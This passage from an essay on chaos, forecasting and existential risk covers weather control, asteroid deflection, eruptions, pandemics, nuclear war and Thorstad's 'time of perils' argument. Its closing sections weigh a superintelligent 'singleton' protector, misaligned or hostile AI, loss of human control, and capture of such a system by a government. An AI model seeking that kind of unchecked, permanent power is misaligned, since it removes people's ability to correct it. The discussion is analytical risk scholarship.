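These interventions are smaller than earlier proposals, but still large. An earlier study found that cooling the sea surface would have to cover around 100,000 square kilometres, and concluded that this was infeasible. Sawada and colleagues think that less than 1,000 square kilometres at a time might be enough, if the location can change as the storm develops. Within that area, the controller removed about half a gram of water vapour from each kilogram of air in the lowest 500 metres. Over 1,000 square kilometres, that comes to roughly 300,000 tonnes of water,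 and operators would have to repeat the removal elsewhere an hour later. Spreading a thin film on the sea to reduce evaporation might have a similar effect, but the team notes that its effectiveness on a real ocean and its side effects are still unknown.

The simulated storm was also easier to control than a real one would be. The same model produced both the storm and the forecasts, so there was no model error, and the controller received accurate hourly readings of wind, temperature and humidity from every second grid point. The team does not claim to have shown that real cyclones are controllable.

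Evidence from real storms is much weaker. In 1961 an aircraft dropped silver iodide into Hurricane Esther, and a second aircraft measured a drop in wind energy near the eye. The American programme Project STORMFURY tested the idea from 1962 to 1981 but never confirmed a reliable effect. A single storm proves little either way, because storms strengthen and weaken on their own and researchers cannot rerun one without the silver iodide.

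Although control can often replace a long forecast, better forecasts would make weather control easier. Once errors reach the size of highs and lows, they double about once a day, and a deliberate push of that size would presumably grow at a similar rate. A push made ten days early could then be about 1,000 times weaker than one made on the last day. But its designers would have to know what effect it would have ten days later, which is possible only while the forecast is still good. Dyson's objection does apply beyond the forecast horizon, where a push certainly changes the weather but nobody can tell whether the change is an improvement. If a superintelligence extended weather forecasts by the six days that seem possible, the necessary force might fall by a factor of $2^6$, or 64.

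### When a short forecast is enough

People can often adapt to a system that they cannot steer. A government can't control the sea, but it can raise its flood defences as the sea rises. The economists Antony Millner and Daniel Heyen studied how far ahead such a decision-maker needs to see in *Prediction: The Long and the Short of It* (2021). In their model, someone chooses a level of activity $X$ in each period, and the best level $\theta$ changes over time. The loss in each period is

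$$\tfrac{1}{2}(X-\theta)^2 + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\alpha\,(\text{change in }X)^2.$$

The first term is the loss from being badly adapted, and the second is the loss from adjusting, scaled by $\alpha$. Because the change is squared, one large jump adds more loss than several small steps covering the same distance, which is a reason to want early warning.

Suppose that a factory's best output rises permanently by 10 units. The table gives its total loss by this formula, if it makes the best use of what it knows and future losses count as much as present ones:

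| When the factory learns of the change | $\alpha = 1$ | $\alpha = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| One year too late | 81 | 55 |
| Just in time | 31 | 5 |
| Many years ahead | 22 | 4 |

With $\alpha = 1$, the last-minute warning saves 50 and all the earlier warning adds only another 9, because a factory that prepares years in advance spends those years making the wrong amount. For a factory with a last-minute warning, making adjustment ten times cheaper cuts the loss from 31 to 5, while a perfect long-range forecast cuts it only to 22. But cheap adjustment can't make up for having no warning at all. Long forecasts become more valuable when adjustment is very expensive. In this example, the earlier warning is worth more than the last-minute one if $\alpha$ is above about 8.

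Millner and Heyen reach a similar conclusion with a more general model, in which forecasts are uncertain and arrive in every period. Even when adjustment is costly and the distant future is very uncertain, short-run forecasts can matter much more than long-run ones. In an article by the American Economic Association, Millner advised policymakers to remember "that you can always adjust".

That is good advice for a factory but not for every danger. The model assumes that the decision-maker survives each loss and can try again. It also assumes that partial adjustment helps a great deal, since moving $X$ halfway to the best level removes three-quarters of the loss from being badly adapted. These assumptions suit a city that can add 10 cm to its sea wall each decade, but not one that must evacuate before a wave arrives. A superintelligence that makes adjustment faster and cheaper, for instance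 by building a sea wall in a month, would reduce the need for long forecasts where gradual adjustment works and in some cases where it doesn't.

### Slow responses, side effects and rivals

Feedback works badly when a system responds slowly to correction and its damage is hard to reverse. If the Atlantic circulation were close to collapse, governments would need years to reduce emissions, and the climate would take longer still to respond. Lohmann's simulations suggest that the warning signs may become clear only after the point of no return. Measuring the ocean every hour would not help, but a better forecast might.

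A push can also affect things that nobody meant to change. Miyoshi and Sun warn that one wing of the Lorenz system may not be better in every respect, and that real weather control would first need social, ethical and legal agreement. Suppose a government weakens a hurricane and a neighbouring country then has a drought. Because the atmosphere is chaotic, nobody could establish what would have happened without the intervention, so nobody could prove whether it caused the drought. A superintelligence could estimate the probability better than people can, but it could not be certain either.

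Several controllers may try to steer the same system toward different goals. The warden's limit of six insects allows for the worst disturbance of two insects a year, so it also covers a rival who adds or removes two a year. A rival who added or removed far more could push the population beyond her control, and one who tampered with her counts could cause her corrections to push the population the wrong way. Intelligence helps less here than one might expect, because a fairly simple controller that measures and acts every second can cancel the pushes of a far more intelligent one that acts once a day. In a war or an arms race, each side also tries to avoid being steered and can act at random, as the robber in the warehouse example does.

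Some systems cannot be used for practice. Ott, Grebogi and Yorke's method begins with a long record of the system and a test of how it responds to small changes. A warden can accept losing a few generations of insects while she learns. But there is no second atmosphere on which to test ways of cooling the planet, and governments will not allow an AI to start small wars to learn how they spread. The AI would have to learn from simulations, history and related systems that are safe to disturb. Any error in its model would carry over into its first real attempt, which might be the only one if the danger could end humanity.

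## Which risks can be reduced without predicting them

A seat belt protects a driver who has no idea when a crash will come. Protection of this kind needs neither a long forecast nor practice on the disaster itself, so a superintelligence might use it against dangers that nobody can predict. How much it would help varies a great deal:

| Danger | How far ahead the timing can be known | Does protection need the timing? | What intelligence would add | What risk remains |
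|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asteroid strike | About a century for known large asteroids | Yes, to deflect one | Faster surveys, heavier spacecraft | Undiscovered objects, misuse of deflection |
| Very large eruption | Perhaps weeks or months, with false alarms | For evacuation, but not for food reserves | Better sensors, food grown without sunlight | The eruption itself |
| Natural pandemic | Not before the first infections | No | Early detection, faster vaccines | A disease that outruns the response |
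| Nuclear war | Days in a crisis, minutes in an accident | Mostly no | Fewer false alarms, better checks on treaties | Leaders who choose to fight |
| Deliberate misuse of technology | Often not at all | Mostly no | Stronger defences, but also stronger weapons | An attacker who finds a gap |

### Asteroids

An asteroid can hit the Earth only if its orbit comes close enough to the Earth's and both bodies reach that point at the same time. The timing is much harder to predict than the distance between the orbits, because a tiny error in an asteroid's estimated speed puts it further from its predicted position on every circuit. After a few centuries it could be anywhere on its orbit. The orbit itself shifts slowly, and Fuentes-Muñoz, Scheeres and colleagues (2023), in *The hazardous km-sized NEOs of the next thousands of years*, found that the gap between the Earth's orbit and that of a large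 asteroid usually stays well known for hundreds of years. Astronomers can therefore rule out many collisions without knowing where the asteroid will be. By February 2023 they had found about 95 per cent of an estimated 962 near-Earth asteroids about a kilometre or more across, and none of those found threatens the Earth in the next 100 years.

Close passes by planets reduce how far ahead an asteroid's path can be predicted. The closer an asteroid comes to a planet, the more sharply its path bends, so two almost identical paths can leave the encounter in quite different directions. Neighbouring paths separate within decades for the asteroid Apophis, but take tens of thousands of years to separate for Eros.

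The asteroid Bennu will pass close to the Earth in September 2135. According to *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu* (2014), the last pass that researchers could calculate well with the data available in 2009 was in 2080. Better measurements have since extended that to 2135, but after that researchers can only estimate probabilities. Universe Today's *OSIRIS-REx got to Know Bennu Really Well* gives a 1 in 1,750 chance of an impact by 2300, and a 1 in 2,700 chance on 24 September 2182, the most dangerous single date. Astronomers can measure the orbit again after the 2135 pass, which would leave 47 years to act before the 2182 date.

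More measurement often resolves uncertainty about a risk. Astronomers gave the asteroid 2024 YR4 a 4.3 per cent chance of hitting the Moon in 2032 until the James Webb Space Telescope observed it twice in February 2026. Those observations allowed them to calculate its orbit more precisely, and NASA (2026) now expects it to miss by 21,200 km.

If an asteroid were on course to hit the Earth, a spacecraft could push it aside. In September 2022 NASA tested this by crashing DART, which weighed about 580 kg, into Dimorphos at 6.1 km per second. Dimorphos is 151 metres wide and orbits a larger asteroid, Didymos. If $M$ is the asteroid's mass, $m$ the spacecraft's mass and $U$ its speed, the collision changes the asteroid's speed by roughly

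$$\Delta v = \beta\,\frac{mU}{M}.$$

The factor $\beta$ is 1 if the spacecraft sticks to the asteroid. It is larger if the impact throws debris backwards, which pushes the asteroid as exhaust pushes a rocket. Without this extra push, DART would have shortened Dimorphos's 11.9-hour orbit by about 7 minutes. Thomas, Naidu and Scheirich (2023), in *Orbital Period Change of Dimorphos Due to the DART Kinetic Impact*, reported a change of 33 minutes. *The Dynamical State of the Didymos System* (2025) puts $\beta$ between 2.2 and 4.9 across the range of densities Dimorphos might have. Makadia, Chesley and colleagues (2026), in *Direct detection of an asteroid’s heliocentric deflection*, found a density near the bottom of that range, which suggests a $\beta$ of a little over 2. They also found that DART had slowed the Didymos system's motion around the Sun by 11.7 micrometres per second.

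The European spacecraft Hera has reached Didymos and Dimorphos. Astronomy Now's *NASA’s spacecraft impact left stadium-sized crater in asteroid, ESA’s Hera reveals* (2026) describes a crater almost as wide as Dimorphos itself and hundreds of unexpected boulders moving around the two asteroids. Dimorphos used to keep one face towards Didymos and now tumbles. The deflection did not depend on predicting any of this. Engineers who are unsure of $\beta$ can also measure the result of one impact and send another spacecraft if necessary.

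Deflecting an asteroid takes time. If the asteroid is on a nearly circular orbit, a push along its direction of travel that changes its speed by $\Delta v$ also changes how long each orbit takes, and after a time $t$ this has moved the asteroid by about $3\,\Delta v\,t$. Moving it by the Earth's radius, 6,400 km, takes a change in speed of 7 cm per second with one year left, but only 7 mm per second with ten years left. DART changed Dimorphos's speed by nearly 3 mm per second, so the same change would have to be made about 25 years before an impact. A kilometre-wide asteroid of the same density has 290 times the mass of Dimorphos and would need 290 times the force for the same change in speed.

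Chaos can make an asteroid easier to deflect. To hit the Earth in 2182, Bennu would have to pass through a *gravitational keyhole* in 2135, a small region from which the Earth's gravity would send it onto a collision course. If the keyhole is 1 km wide, moving Bennu by about a kilometre beforehand is enough to make it miss the keyhole. Engineers would also have to avoid pushing it into another keyhole, and *Orbit and Bulk Density of the OSIRIS-REx Target Asteroid (101955) Bennu* lists 78 keyholes.

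A superintelligence could speed up the surveys and build heavier spacecraft. New telescopes should find hundreds of thousands more near-Earth objects, according to AAS Nova's *Asteroid 2024 YR4 Won’t Hit the Moon, New JWST Observations Show* (2026). Some are so small that they fade from view before ground-based telescopes can rule out an impact, but an asteroid ten metres wide is no danger to humanity. Comets from the outer solar system are a more serious problem, because astronomers may discover one only a year or two before it arrives.

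Deflection also creates a new danger, because someone could use the technology to steer an asteroid towards the Earth. The philosopher David Thorstad (2022) notes in *Existential risk pessimism and the time of perils* that leading writers on existential risk, including Ord, think research on deflection is a bad idea for this reason. Ord estimates the natural risk to be so low that even a small chance of misuse could outweigh it.

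### Very large eruptions

The largest volcanic eruptions throw out more than 1,000 cubic kilometres of rock and ash. The last one happened in New Zealand about 25,000 years ago. The main danger to humanity comes from sulphur that reaches the upper atmosphere and dims sunlight for several years, causing harvests to fail around the world. Ord puts the existential risk at about 1 in 10,000 per century, a hundred times his figure for asteroids.

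Rising magma cracks the rock above it, lifts the ground and releases gas. Before Mount Pinatubo erupted in the Philippines in 1991, these signs gave about ten weeks' warning, long enough to evacuate tens of thousands of people. But nobody has monitored a volcano before an eruption of the largest kind, and similar signs often fade without an eruption. As with earthquakes, the important quantities are kilometres underground. Better instruments might improve the warnings but would not stop the eruption. The research group Rethink Priorities thinks that AI could perhaps predict such events or reduce their effects, but may not be able to prevent them completely.

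Food reserves can protect against a volcanic eruption even if nobody can predict when it will happen. If an eruption cut harvests by 30 per cent for three years, the total shortfall would be nine-tenths of one year's harvest. A reserve of that size would cover it whether the eruption came next year or in 5,000 years. That is much more than countries store now, and they would have to keep replacing the stored food. An advanced AI could make this protection cheaper by developing cold-tolerant crops, or factories that grow edible microbes without sunlight. These would also help after an asteroid strike or a nuclear war, since both could darken the sky.

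### Pandemics

Most new human diseases come from animals. A pandemic can start when one person meets one animal carrying a virus with the right mutations, and no forecaster could predict the day. Researchers can identify the places and species from which a pandemic is more likely to start, which helps them decide where to look for the first cases.

Finding an outbreak early matters because infections can grow exponentially. If they double every four days, an outbreak detected three weeks sooner will have about 1/38 as many infections when it is found. Laboratories can search sewage for any genetic material that is spreading unusually fast, without knowing beforehand which virus to expect.

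Some protection can be in place before an outbreak. If each infected person infects three others on average, the outbreak shrinks once precautions block more than two-thirds of infections. Suppose cleaner indoor air halves transmission and masks halve what is left. Each infected person then infects $3\times0.5\times0.5 = 0.75$ others on average, and the disease dies out. Both measures work against many airborne viruses.

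Greater intelligence would help a lot against pandemics, though it isn't the only limit on the response. In 2020 researchers designed a COVID-19 vaccine within days of receiving the virus's genetic sequence, but testing and manufacturing took most of the year. A superintelligence might shorten this by developing vaccines that protect against whole families of viruses and preparing factories in advance. It could probably make a natural pandemic very unlikely to threaten humanity's survival.

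An engineered pandemic is harder to rule out, because its designers could choose a disease that defeats the existing defences. Ord puts this risk at about 3 per cent per century. Rethink Priorities says that a lasting solution requires either technology that does not favour attackers, or an AI that stops people from using such weapons. Nobody knows yet whether defence will have the advantage, and such an AI might require more surveillance than people would accept.

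### Nuclear war

In September 1983 the Soviet early-warning system reported five incoming American missiles. The officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged it a false alarm. Sunlight reflecting off clouds had triggered the satellites' sensors. No study of world politics could have predicted the date of that alarm, but governments can make false alarms less dangerous without knowing when the next one will come.

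Suppose a serious false alarm happens once every ten years and has a 1 per cent chance of leading to war. The yearly risk of war from false alarms is then 1 in 1,000. If better sensors halve the number of alarms, and leaders have enough extra time to halve the chance of a wrong decision, the risk falls to 1 in 4,000. Keeping fewer missiles ready for immediate launch could give leaders that time. An advanced AI could also help countries check that their rivals are keeping to a treaty.

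Deliberate war is a different problem. AI forecasters may now match the best human teams on political questions that resolve within months. A warning of war could give diplomats time to act, but it might also persuade one side to attack first. An AI that could locate every enemy submarine would also make attacking first more tempting, because countries rely on hidden submarines to retaliate. Rethink Priorities expects wars between great powers to be even harder to prevent than natural disasters, and warns that AI could speed up arms races.

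The remaining risk of extinction is probably smaller than the risk of war. *Extinction risk and longtermism*, a reply to Thorstad, argues that a nuclear war might kill most people but probably not everyone. Food reserves would improve the survivors' chances, whatever caused the war.

### People who misuse new technology

Technology that improves defences can also provide new weapons. Nielsen (2025) argues in *ASI existential risk* that the basic danger of superintelligence is that it gives power and makes dangerous technologies much easier to create, even if the AI never escapes human control. In his view, much alignment work therefore speeds progress towards catastrophic capabilities. An AI that reliably does what its user intends will also do what a murderer intends, unless something prevents it.

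Suppose that each group able to build a catastrophic weapon has a 1 in 1,000,000 chance per year of using it. With ten such groups, the total risk is 1 in 100,000 a year. If AI raises the number of groups to 10,000, the risk becomes

$$1-(1-10^{-6})^{10{,}000} \approx 1\%.$$

None of the groups has become more dangerous, but at that rate a catastrophe within a century is more likely than not.

Unlike a volcano, an attacker also adapts to defences. Suppose that 95 of the 100 companies that make DNA to order check orders for parts of dangerous viruses. If attackers chose a company at random, 95 per cent of their orders would be checked. But a determined attacker will look for one of the other five companies. Checks at all 100 would close that gap, although the attacker might then try to disguise the order or build DNA-making equipment at home.

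A more intelligent defender could search for such gaps before attackers do, and could develop protections that each work against many weapons. Its success would depend on how capable the attackers' own AI was. Attackers can be hard to predict simply because they hide their plans or choose a target at random, which has little to do with chaos.

### How a small risk adds up

None of these methods brings a risk to exactly zero. If the yearly risk of a catastrophe that ends humanity is $r$ and never changes, the chance of surviving for $n$ years is

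$$(1-r)^n.$$

| Yearly risk | Survives 100 years | Survives 10,000 years | Survives 1,000,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 90% | 0.005% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 99% | 37% | practically 0 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.9% | 90% | 0.005% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 99.99% | 99% | 37% |

A superintelligence that cut the annual risk of human extinction from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100,000 would have made a major achievement, but humanity would still be very unlikely to last a million years.

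Humanity can have a good chance of surviving indefinitely if existential risk keeps falling fast enough, even if it never reaches zero. Suppose the risk is 10 per cent in the first century and halves every century after that. The later risks then add up to no more than the first, and the chance of surviving for ever is about 81 per cent. If the risk instead falls to a half, then a third, then a quarter of its original level in successive centuries, and so on, the chance of survival is 47 per cent after 1,000 centuries and keeps falling towards zero. To eliminate existential risk in any useful sense, a superintelligence would therefore have to keep improving humanity's protection, or make the remaining risk so small that it hardly mattered even over millions of years.

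### Why Thorstad doubts that the danger will pass

Thorstad uses similar arithmetic against the view that reducing existential risk is worth vastly more than other good causes. In his simplest model, every century of human life has the same value $v$ and the same risk $r$ of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

$$\frac{v(1-r)}{r}.$$

At a risk of 20 per cent per century, not far above Ord's overall estimate of one in six, the future is worth four centuries like this one. At 0.1 per cent it is worth 999. In this model, reducing this century's risk by a tenth of its level is worth a tenth of a century, however high the risk was. A higher risk leaves more to prevent now, but it also shortens the future that people would gain by preventing it, and the two effects cancel out.

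The result changes if the risk is high for a while and then drops, which Thorstad calls the *time of perils* hypothesis. The table gives the value of the same reduction, measured in centuries, if the risk stays at 20 per cent until the drop:

| Risk per century after the drop | Drop after 2 centuries | Drop after 10 centuries | Drop after 50 centuries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.1% | 16 | 2.8 | 0.1 |
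| 0.01% | 160 | 26.9 | 0.1 |

The value becomes very large only if the risk falls soon and then stays very low. Even a risk of 0.1 per cent per century, about 1 in 100,000 a year, is 200 times lower than the risk Thorstad assumes for the dangerous period.

Thorstad doubts the usual reasons for expecting such a drop. Ord hopes that humanity will grow wiser, and in particular more patient and more united. Thorstad replies that several countries already contain at least 5 per cent of the world's people each, so uniting the world would make the problem at most twenty times as important to them. The economist Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that richer societies will spend more on safety. Thorstad thinks this is probably the best argument, but objects that the largest risks come from new technology, while Aschenbrenner's model assumes they come from consumption. Countries also spend too little on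 safety when most of the benefit goes to others.

Settlements in space would help against asteroids and eruptions. But natural risks are a tiny part of Ord's estimate of total existential risk, and Thorstad sees little reason to think a few colonists on Mars could escape a hostile superintelligence.

These objections are persuasive against the arguments they address, but they don't cover the possibility that AI itself could end the dangerous period, which Thorstad mentions only in a footnote.

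### Could a benign superintelligence keep the risk low?

*Extinction risk and longtermism* replies that a benign superintelligence might become a *singleton*, a single power with a permanent advantage over all competitors, and use that advantage to neutralise the other existential risks. Carl Shulman, quoted by Rethink Priorities, thinks that if civilisation survives, the rate of existential catastrophe will quite likely approach zero within a few centuries, partly because aligned AI would block threats from misaligned AI and many other sources.

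The reply also objects to treating every danger as a constant yearly risk. Nuclear weapons threaten humanity for as long as they exist, but the arrival of superintelligence may be more of a one-time risk, like crossing a road. That is a good objection if the first superintelligence prevents dangerous rivals. If people keep building more powerful systems, each may bring a new risk.

Uncertainty about the yearly risk of extinction also improves the odds of a long future. The economist Nicholas Stern's review of climate change assumed a risk of 1 in 1,000 a year. Another economist, Yew-Kwang Ng, thinks this is at least ten times too high. If 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000 are equally likely to be the true figure, humanity has an 18 per cent chance of surviving 10,000 years. Using the average of the two risks gives only 0.4 per cent, because it ignores the possibility that the true risk is much lower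 than the average.

*Extinction risk and longtermism* suggests a 5 or 10 per cent chance that something will ensure humanity's long-term survival, though its author calls this a subjective judgement. If Thorstad's model includes a 5 per cent chance that risk falls to 0.01 per cent per century after two centuries, and otherwise doesn't fall at all, reducing this century's risk by a tenth is worth about eight centuries instead of a tenth of a century. If the risk could fall to one in a million per century, the same reduction would be worth 800 centuries. Thorstad's critics therefore need some reason to give a benign singleton more than a negligible chance, but they don't have to show that one is likely.

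Rethink Priorities lists 18 premises that a strong version of this argument may need. Some are claims about AI, and others are moral claims, such as that future lives will be good. If all 18 were necessary and independent, and each had a 75 per cent chance of being true, the chance that all of them held would be 0.56 per cent. This illustrative figure is probably too low, since some premises may be unnecessary and many would tend to be true together. For example, an AI powerful enough to prevent pandemics would also be more likely to defeat a misaligned rival.

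Chaos weakens the premise that an aligned AI could solve the other risks, but only where the solution depends on a long forecast. The AI could not foresee every consequence of a policy a century ahead, or be certain when the climate would change abruptly. Most of the dangers above could be reduced without such predictions. Bennu's path after 2135 is uncertain, but astronomers can measure it again, and a food reserve helps whenever a shortage occurs.

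Other premises depend on power and coordination. The AI would have to stop misaligned rivals, and its owners would have to keep it away from people who would misuse it. It would also have to deal with dangers nobody has thought of yet. These are hard to foresee because they have no precedent, even when nothing chaotic is involved.

The AI would also have to stay aligned for as long as it was in charge. Computers can copy a set of goals exactly and compare the copies, so errors need not accumulate as they do in a chaotic system. Exact copying would not help if the original goals were wrong, or if the AI came to interpret them differently as the world changed. If the AI removed every other danger but had a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of failing disastrously, humanity's chance of lasting 10,000 years would again be 37 per cent.

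### The dangers of permanent protection

An AI that cannot predict what people will do can still watch them and intervene. To correct errors as they arise, a controller must measure continually, so the harder individual behaviour is to forecast, the more an AI acting as a permanent protector would have to rely on constant surveillance.

Surveillance on that scale would make many mistakes. Suppose that 1,000 of the world's 8 billion people are planning a catastrophic attack, and that an AI correctly judges 99.9 per cent of both attackers and innocent people. It would identify 999 attackers but miss one, who might be enough to cause a catastrophe. It would also accuse about 8 million innocent people, though a more accurate system would accuse fewer. Rethink Priorities asks which freedoms people would have to give up for such protection, and at what point that loss would become unacceptable.

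Concentrated control could fail in a worse way if a government or company took over the protector and used it to stay in power indefinitely. Nobody could remove it, because the protector would have an advantage over all competitors. That could itself be an existential catastrophe, even if everyone survived. Even well-meaning controllers might make a mistake that no rival was free to point out or correct. Dividing control among several institutions would reduce this danger, but one of them could then more easily block an urgent response or start competing with the others.

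Some protections require much less power over people. Food reserves, clean indoor air and broad vaccines do not depend on watching anyone, and screening DNA orders for dangerous sequences affects only the people who place the orders. These measures could greatly reduce the danger from eruptions and pandemics, and would help somewhat after a nuclear war. They would not stop a misaligned superintelligence or a weapon that works against every available defence, and the argument for a permanent protector is hardest to dismiss in those cases.
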